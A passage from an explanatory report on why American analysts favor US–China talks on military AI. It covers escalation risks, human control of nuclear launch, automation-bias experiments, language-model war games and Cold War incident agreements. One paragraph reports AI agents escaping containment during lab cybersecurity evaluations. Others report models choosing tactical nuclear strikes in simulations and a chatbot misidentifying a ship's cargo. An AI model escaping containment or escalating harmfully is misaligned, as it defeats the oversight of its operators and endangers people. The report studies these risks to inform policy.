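# Why American arms controllers and defense analysts favor US–China talks on military AI

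## The analysts and their reasoning about how AI could start an unwanted war

Military AI includes software that sorts intelligence, suggests targets or handles personnel files. It also includes autonomous systems, which are vehicles, weapons or programs that select some of their own actions after people launch them. The United States and China are adopting AI across their armed forces, each watching what the other does. A group of American analysts argues that the two governments should talk about military AI while they continue to compete. The analysts worry most about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident or misunderstanding without either government choosing it.

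Several of these analysts work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy institute in Washington. Its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at CNAS and former adviser in the White House and Congress, made the case for talks with Beijing in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written with Daniel Remler. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has also worked in the Pentagon's policy office. He and Lauren Kahn have written about the lessons Cold War diplomacy offers for military AI. The Arms Control Association, also in Washington, came to the subject through its work on nuclear disarmament and treaties.

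The analysts' proposals are either confidence-building measures or arms control. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as notification, information-sharing or a rule of conduct, meant to prevent war by accident or misreading without limiting arsenals. Arms control is an agreement not to develop, field or use certain weapons, or not to use them in certain ways. Horowitz and Scharre make this distinction in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the fullest statement of the group's reasoning, and cover only confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also classes the current US–China talks on AI as confidence-building, because they include no enforcement or verification and do not change the balance of AI power.

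The analysts repeatedly make three proposals. The first is that Washington and Beijing keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, a principle their leaders endorsed in 2024. The second is a channel for officials to reach each other when AI is involved in a crisis. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The third is that the two militaries agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

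### From a skipped test to a crisis

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol ship is working near a disputed reef in the South China Sea when a Chinese navy ship cuts across its bow. The two collide, shots follow, and each government has to decide what the other intended.

The trouble could have begun years earlier, during testing. In the example, the American ship went to sea without trials against a vessel that steers at it on purpose. A navy that expects its rival to field autonomous ships soon has a reason to field its own sooner, and it can save time by testing less. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with less reliable ships and neither gains a lead. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

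In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses the V-22 Osprey as an example of a military cutting tests under schedule pressure. The aircraft, which has tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. The program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic hazard that caused the April 2000 crash, which killed 19. The case is weaker evidence that competition with rivals leads militaries to cut tests, since the program manager blamed a funding deadline and Scharre cites no foreign competitor. He also grants that militaries have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that work.

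More recent evidence better supports the link to rivalry. When Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered AI into a variety of military systems, he declared that "speed wins". The legal affairs site Lawfare quoted him as adding that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what people intend and what the system does. Hegseth was stating priorities, and his words don't show whether anyone has dropped a test.

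Speed makes the encounter at sea more dangerous. Machines react faster than people, so a force that keeps a person in every decision may lose to one that does not. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made bad decisions faster. Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" and Americans about "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to follow and therefore to stop.

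In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre compared this to stock markets, where trading programs that react within milliseconds have caused sudden "flash crashes". Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but war has no regulator to impose them, and Scharre fears a "flash war". He expects the change to take decades, and today's automation is narrow, such as the mode in which a warship automatically shoots down incoming missiles once its crew switches it on. But the collision at the reef could escalate with little more automation than that. If the Chinese ship also has an automatic defense, two programs that nobody has run against each other could exchange fire before anyone understands that the ships have touched.

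A human captain might still have backed away. Crews in disputed waters work under guidance that amounts to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and they judge which part matters more at a given moment. Horowitz and Scharre argue that an autonomous system will follow its programming even where the rules no longer fit the commander's purpose, and that no commander can foresee every situation when setting the rules. The American ship, programmed to return fire, would therefore fire back. Its operators may also be unable to stop it, because autonomy is useful partly for keeping a vessel working when the radio link fails, and without that link the vessel can't receive new orders. As a precedent, Horowitz and Scharre cite the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought after their governments had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news traveled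 slowly.

Part of this reasoning is out of date. In January 2021 the two authors could write that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand broad guidance. Language models now act on loosely worded instructions every day, and one could sensibly discuss that guidance about territorial claims. A newer worry is whether such systems stay within the limits people set. According to Ben Hayum of CNAS, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. The problem of the lost radio link has not changed.

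Beijing then has to work out whether Washington ordered the act, the ship followed a rule that a programmer wrote months before, or something malfunctioned. These look alike from the outside. Horowitz and Scharre concede that governments have always had this doubt about each other's crews, who do not always act as their leaders wish. An autonomous ship adds doubt about whether any person intended the act at all. Leaders who guess wrong may respond to a malfunction as if it were an attack. A government that did order the shot could also use the doubt to blame a software error.

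Incidents with remotely piloted craft are already common enough to give some idea of the risk. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019. Neither incident led to war, perhaps because neither craft carried a crew. That is a reason to doubt that the loss of a machine alone would start one. Restraint would be harder if an autonomous ship killed Chinese sailors.

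Talks can do more to reduce doubt about intent than to prevent software failures. Diplomats cannot test anyone's software, and Scharre named better testing inside the Pentagon, which needs no Chinese consent, as the most important near-term step. But each government needs the other's help to remove doubt about intent. Stokes and Remler argue that exchanging views can help the two powers tell accidents from intended uses, and one question they want discussed is what happens when one country's drone ship collides with another's.

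AI could also start a war by giving people bad information that they then act on. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared in spring 2026 to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" comes from one source who spoke to CNN, and nothing in the account involves an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Scharre had warned about this risk as well, citing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. If the report is right, rules for drone ships would not have helped, but a working channel to Beijing would at least have let someone ask about the cargo.

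### Competition without an "arms race"

Despite these dangers, Horowitz and Scharre call concerns about an "AI arms race" overblown. One reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like computers or the internal combustion engine than a missile. The other is that military spending on it is small. Scharre uses the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals raise military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent, against a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said, "That's not even a priority." He admitted to the Carnegie Council that he was being "a little bit pedantic" about the term "arms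 race", but he has kept to his strict use of it.

Scharre's 1 percent figure does not quite meet Wallace's definition, because the definition concerns growth and the figure is a share of one year's budget. A small program can double every year and stay small for some time. The figure was also a couple of years old when Scharre quoted it in 2025, and it leaves out private companies, which do most of the spending on AI. Scharre's reply that most of what these companies build is not weapons is fair.

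The Arms Control Association uses the term "arms race" more freely. In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, the association's study of emerging military technology, Bugos (2023) writes that an arms race is "arguably already underway". She is writing about six technologies together, including hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, so the two views conflict less than the wording suggests.

Whether the competition is called a race matters little for the purpose of talks. The underlying mechanism is what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself leave others less secure. Two countries can face this dilemma even if their budgets are modest. Scharre thinks the word "race" itself does harm, because officials who believe they are in one have more reason to skip tests, and he advises governments to avoid the word.

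Scharre favors competing with China in AI. His book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a contest for leadership in AI over data, computing hardware, human talent and institutions, meaning the organizations that put the other three to use. In CFR's *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a podcast interview about the book, he says that the United States has large advantages over China in hardware and talent and should press both. He wants it to hold on to the choke points in chipmaking, so that Washington can control China's access to the most advanced hardware, and to admit more skilled immigrants, including Chinese scientists. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review of the book, counts him among those who want the country to step up its contest with China.

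Weaknesses in the technology endanger both countries. In the same CFR interview, Scharre describes a Pentagon research project that trained a system to detect people by showing it Marines walking around. The project's staff then challenged the Marines to reach the system's robot from 300 meters away without being detected. All of them succeeded, including two who somersaulted the whole distance, one who crept along under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree. Today's models would probably be harder to fool this way. But enemies look for situations the training didn't cover, and both militaries use much the same commercial technology, so neither can assume that only the other's systems will fail.

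By November 2025 Scharre was arguing, with Stokes and Josh Wallin, that Washington should pursue superiority in military AI and still "look for opportunities to work with China on mutual AI security risks". Their Breaking Defense article, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025), gives human control over nuclear weapons as the first example. It presents talks and standards largely as ways for the United States to shape the rules before others do, which suits an administration intent on winning.

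### What the reasoning leaves open

If this reasoning is right, both governments have an interest in avoiding a war that neither chose, but talks might not serve that interest. Beijing could share it and still use the meetings for something else, or the two sides could agree on principles that never reach the people who write a ship's software. Horowitz and Scharre accept that confidence-building works only where interests overlap. They cite cyberspace as a warning, where the United States, China and Russia lack clearly shared interests and several rounds of dialogue on codes of conduct have had no substantive success.

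Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) make a more modest argument, which is easier to defend, in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Governments cannot be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of war until armies have fought with it, but dialogue may help them learn some of this sooner. On this view, talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement, though Horowitz and his colleagues also think Cold War-style measures are unlikely to succeed today unless governments adapt them.

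The analysts also acknowledge a drawback. If American officials explain how they test military AI, and China's military learns from it, Chinese systems will have fewer accidents but will also work better in a war against the United States. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only the outline of the process and withholding technical detail. The Pentagon already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct them without sharing its own. Civilian research on AI safety raises the same difficulty, since the knowledge also has military uses. Horowitz and Scharre say governments would have to weigh whether a rival with unreliable AI is worse than one with good AI, but they don't answer the question themselves.

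Whether Americans should want Chinese military AI to work well probably depends on the system. An American admiral would want Chinese collision-avoidance software to work, but not Chinese targeting software. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI safety research in general in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, where they say that both the security risks and the benefits of cooperating with a rival depend on the specific area. This makes the trade-off manageable in principle, but it also makes "cooperation on AI safety" too vague for an agenda item.

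The group divides on how far to go beyond talking. The defense analysts want the other side to be predictable and American innovation left alone. Stokes and Remler promise measures that avoid "unrealistic constraints" on it. In a panel discussion published as CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz is skeptical of formal arms control for a general-purpose technology ("it's not like we had arms control for electricity") and prefers to "buy down risk" with transparency, standards and rules of the road. A practical argument for this side is that limits on a drone's software are hard to verify, because an inspector cannot see the programming from the outside, whereas anyone nearby can watch how the drone behaves.

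Bugos sees the same steps as a beginning. She thinks governments can put crisis communications, shared definitions, norms and confidence-building measures in place within about five years. Over ten years or more, she wants these to lay the foundation for arms control arrangements among several countries, which would be more formal than confidence-building measures but not necessarily legally binding. Talks that never went beyond exchanging views would fall short of her goal, though Horowitz might think they had achieved most of what talks can.

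The two camps differ less than their vocabulary suggests, because analysts who are wary of limits are prepared to discuss some, at least on nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre consider, among other measures, an agreement to rule out automatic nuclear launch and another to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines and aircraft. Both would have states give up a use of a weapon, which is arms control by Horowitz and Scharre's own definition.

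## Human control of nuclear launch, and what experiments say about it

Human control is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use a weapon. Governments readily endorse it for nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will decide on nuclear use (Jensen, Reynolds et al., *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). The American analysts want more than this but disagree about how much. Some concentrate on a firm promise about the order to launch, while others want rules for the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand.

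### What governments would promise

The narrowest version is a pledge that Horowitz and Scharre outlined for consideration in a 2021 CNAS report. Nuclear powers would agree that a person makes every launch decision, so that a software fault could not fire a nuclear weapon by itself. The agreement could be a treaty with verification, but they saw some value even in a public statement by one government, because it might calm the others. American officers had already made such statements. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, answered "No. We do not" to the idea of automating American nuclear retaliation.

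The two authors also proposed banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines and aircraft. The ban covers only craft that are meant to return, so missiles, bombs and torpedoes would remain legal. A crew on board can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the radio link. As far as the authors knew, no state had such an uncrewed craft in service, which should make the ban easier to agree on. Russia was the most likely to object, because its officers had talked about an uncrewed nuclear bomber and it was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed undersea drone, the Status-6. The ban would not affect that drone if it only makes one-way trips, as a torpedo does.

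Shanahan, who has since retired, calls automated launch "relatively easy to proscribe" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) and worries more about the rest of nuclear command and control. The term covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems of this kind, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. For example, an analyst with no nuclear duties might have a language model summarize reports of Chinese missile movements. Her assessment could go into a longer one and then into a briefing for the president, who may never learn that a model wrote the first draft. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants military and intelligence leaders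 to study where else AI could influence such decisions.

France, Britain and the United States have already made a promise broad enough to cover that briefing. In a 2022 paper, they told the United Nations that they would keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers much more than the launch order. China was not a party to the paper, and Shanahan points out that similar wording was in the draft of the American political declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

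It is uncertain how much AI these systems already contain. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. A year later Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so.

Kimball also asks for the most. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, since governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. He wants a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Militaries would report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. He also wants governments to move away from postures that call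 for prompt nuclear retaliation. Arms controllers wanted this long before AI, but it is relevant to AI too, because a leader with more time can question a machine's output. The audits look hardest to get, since a good description of a nuclear command network would also help an attacker.

Another set of proposals came out of a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run this one since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published their proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Baptista and Chen (2026) of Reuters describe them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson proposes that only humans be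 allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against an AI system deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

Sisson and Jiang deal with a danger that the 2021 pledge leaves out. If an American program broke into a Chinese nuclear network by mistake, Beijing might take it for the start of an attack meant to disable its weapons, even though nobody had launched anything. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

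### What the pledge would cost

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts it has this capability can wait when it receives a warning, but one that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of an attack has a reason to automate launch.

The Soviet Union built a nuclear launch system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

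Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system nicknamed Dead Hand, could have reduced the risk of a hasty launch, because leaders who expect retaliation to happen without them have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Horowitz and Scharre concede that ruling out such systems could make a frightened government quicker to fire. A pledge of human control might well have permitted Perimeter, since an official in a bunker would have made the final decision, even though that official would have known little beyond what the sensors reported.

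China would give up more than the United States by renouncing automated retaliation. It has far fewer warheads, although it is adding to them quickly, so it has more reason to fear a first strike. AI may increase that fear. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and have more incentive to strike first. American negotiators who want China to renounce automated retaliation permanently might therefore have to discuss how the United States tracks Chinese submarines, which the proposed pledges do not cover.

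Horowitz and Scharre think that if China signed an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch and then cheated, the harm to the other side would be small. Most governments would sign only if the promise matched what they already did. The United States wants people in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, so it would give up nothing by keeping its word while another state broke it. This argument is correct but incomplete. A secret Chinese launch system could malfunction and destroy American cities with or without an agreement, but cheating would also falsely reassure American planners, who might then be less careful to avoid triggering it.

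The argument is weaker if automation brings an advantage, and a later experiment by Horowitz suggests that it might. Schwartz and Horowitz gave a sample of British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Each respondent read a randomly assigned warning. Some warnings were vague, some threatened nuclear use explicitly, and some of the explicit ones said that an automated system would carry out the threat. Respondents found explicit threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. In all three samples there was some evidence that automation made a threat even more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The finding is in tension with the 2021 report, where Horowitz and Scharre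 wrote that a claim to have built a dead hand no leader could stop would not be credible.

A government would have to break the pledge openly to use this advantage, however, because a launch system can't frighten people who don't know about it. Doing so would harden public opinion against it. Members of the public who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, and were more willing to spend on defense, than those who read the vague one. Secret cheating would serve mainly as insurance, and the 2021 estimate seems about right for that case. It does not cover a government that abandons the pledge during a crisis to make a threat work.

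### How people treat a machine's advice

A pledge of human control is most useful if the person in control exercises judgment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice from AI in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Respondents had to decide whether an airplane in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the plane was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look at it.

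In most rounds, the respondents then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer when an algorithm disagreed with them. Horowitz and Kahn, who measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, estimate that this group changed their answer 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Most heads of state presumably fall somewhere in the middle.

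These figures measure reliance on AI more than error, because some people who changed their answer were correcting a mistake. The results are also weak evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

The respondents were also not soldiers. A follow-up study suggests that this mattered, although Horowitz and Kahn had argued that it hardly did for such a simple task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The estimates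 are 8.3 and 18.2 percent when counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

The cadets also took testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The comparison group changed its answers at nearly the same rate in both cases. This is modest support for Shanahan's disclosure rule, since it suggests that trained people can use information about a source's reliability.

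The study does not show that officers are safe from automation bias. The cadets were about 22 years old and took the survey for a little course credit, and the public had done the task three years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also no better than the public at accepting correct advice, and rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 despite correct information from the ship's combat system.

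### What language models do in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared the advice that language models and human professionals give in a crisis. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played out a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and a swarm of small Chinese militia boats. Each team first advised the president on how to respond and on the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, each team had to advise the president after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The scenario had the president use the weapon regardless of the team's earlier advice. The researchers then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams in the same game.

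The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the differences were toward restraint, since all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the experts did, and GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese boats more often than the other two models. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change their choices. These models are now very old, and the numbers probably no longer apply to anything a military would use.

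A result about the human participants may be more lasting. The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and found no detectable effect on what the experts recommended. With only 48 teams, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes the West Point finding look less reassuring, because these were experienced professionals who had been told how accurate the weapon was.

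In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

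All-out nuclear war was rarer, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents escalated choices that were already severe.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of games without a time limit and in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have thought it overly cautious. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario.

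No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show that models are more warlike than human leaders. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders risked losing real cities. The game also rewarded winning, and each model played only 13 times.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, got much calmer results with a different format, multiple-choice questions. They tested eight American and Chinese models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and the researchers varied which country the model advised. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

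In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of the time, though every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time. The results probably differ from those of Payne's game largely because a model answering a single question has no opponent to beat or losing position to recover from. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

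The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. A commander who asked once would see a single recommendation with a reason attached, and it would look settled even though another run might have produced a different one.

### Approval without judgment

None of these experiments tested how people use a model's advice in a nuclear crisis, which a pledge of human control would still allow. The surveys gave people advice about airplanes, and the war games had models decide alone. The experiments show that people sometimes accept bad advice from a machine, and that a model's advice can depend on a deadline or on chance. No one knows yet how trained officers would behave inside a real command system, with colleagues, procedures and several sources of warning.

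The pledge still has a fairly clear weakness. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning that software has assembled from many sensors, and picks the first option on a short list that a model helped to write. The government has kept its promise because a person made the decision, but that person may have contributed very little to it. The official in the Perimeter bunker would have been in much the same position.

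The larger proposals aim to give the person who approves a launch more time and information. Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation would add time, and under Shanahan's disclosure rule the president would know which parts of the briefing came from a model. The United States could adopt either one, and train its own officers, without China's agreement. Jiang's proposal for a shared definition of human control most needs talks, because the United States cannot settle alone what China means by the term. To be useful, the definition would have to specify what the person must know before approving a launch and how long they must have to think, but both governments keep those details of their nuclear procedures secret.

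## Hotlines and incident rules, and what the Cold War record shows

A ship's conduct at sea is easier to check than a nuclear procedure, because other ships can see it. Partly for this reason, American analysts consider rules for encounters between autonomous systems one of the easier things to agree on with Beijing. Their models are two Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow, one that set up a hotline for national leaders and one that set rules for ships' captains.

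### What Washington and Moscow agreed

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a hotline that carried written messages between their leaders by teleprinter. A leader could use it to explain an ambiguous act before the other side responded. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying toward a damaged US ship, a movement that Soviet commanders might have taken for an intervention.

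The navies had a more frequent problem. After the Soviet fleet moved from its coasts into the open ocean in the 1960s, its encounters with American forces became dangerous. Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, lists low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping of ships and mock attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, after only two rounds of talks.

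*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the main rules of the U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, avoid disrupting the other navy's formations and avoid maneuvering in busy shipping lanes. A ship sent to watch another had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. The agreement set no minimum distances. It left out encounters between submarines at American insistence, as *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes.

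Standard signals let a captain tell the other navy's ships what his ship was about to do. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft, and passed reports of incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working. According to FAS, the first of these meetings led to a 1973 protocol against mock attacks on nonmilitary ships. The US and Russian navies were still holding the annual review in May 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea.

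The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first ten years. Pedrozo is too generous in crediting the agreement with all but eliminating dangerous ship handling and flying for 40 years, since Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988. It is also hard to know how much of the decline the agreement caused, because both governments already wanted calmer relations. At the same Moscow summit, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on strategic nuclear weapons.

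An episode from 1983, when US–Soviet relations were very bad, is better evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in a message that the Pacific Fleet commander, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the Soviet ships stopped.

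### An agreement for autonomous systems

In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and US forces had to bring the drone down (Arms Control Association, *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea*, 2023). In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who works with CNAS, writes that the Russian pilots' behavior would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He concludes that governments need to extend the old rules to uncrewed craft.

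Horowitz and Scharre outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their 2021 CNAS report, as an idea to examine and not yet a recommendation. It need not be legally binding, but governments would have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect. Under such an agreement, Washington might notify Beijing before sending an uncrewed patrol ship near a disputed reef. Paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast would show how autonomous the ship was. Its software would follow a "shoot-second" rule, firing only if someone fired on it. If the ship behaved oddly, Chinese officers could use a military line to ask at once whether this was intentional. The two governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as airliner routes.

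The markings may be hard to get right. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show real missiles, but a navy can paint any symbol on a hull, whether or not it is accurate. Many systems also switch between modes, and operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misreads could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

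Off-limits areas are politically difficult because incidents are most likely where governments dispute who owns the water, and a government that keeps its drones out might seem to be giving up its claim. Shugart doubts that either side would accept permanent zones. He suggests that during a crisis, militaries could instead announce areas where their uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. He also wants a way to report that a craft has "gone rogue" and its operators no longer control it.

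Washington could adopt the shoot-second rule without waiting for China. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing that one will drive on the right side of the road, which works if everyone wants to avoid a crash. But Shugart points out that in modern naval combat the side that attacks effectively first tends to win, and that Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack. A commander expecting war within the hour would therefore see the rule as a disadvantage. The rule is easier to accept for a drone ship than for a destroyer, because a drone ship has no crew to put at risk by waiting for the first shot.

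*Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn 2023) also calls for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, but gives more attention to what happens after an accident. Militaries have no established procedure for an accident caused by a machine that acted without a person's decision. Kahn wants one that determines who is responsible and gives both governments a way to back down. She thinks the timing is good because AI is mature enough for militaries to want it, but its military uses can still be influenced.

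Rules on behavior also avoid the need to inspect a drone ship's software. An inspector might learn how to defeat the ship, so its owner would hesitate to allow the inspection, and the owner could install a new version after the inspector left. A nearby Chinese crew needs only radar and a camera to record whether an American drone ship kept its distance and gave the right signals.

Watching a ship does not fully reveal how it will behave, though. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an update can quickly change a system's behavior. Some rules are also visible only when someone breaks them. Observers could watch a drone ship pass a hundred Chinese vessels safely and still learn little about how it would respond to an incoming missile. Rules on distance and signaling are therefore easier to check than a promise not to fire first.

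### The wider record of arms control

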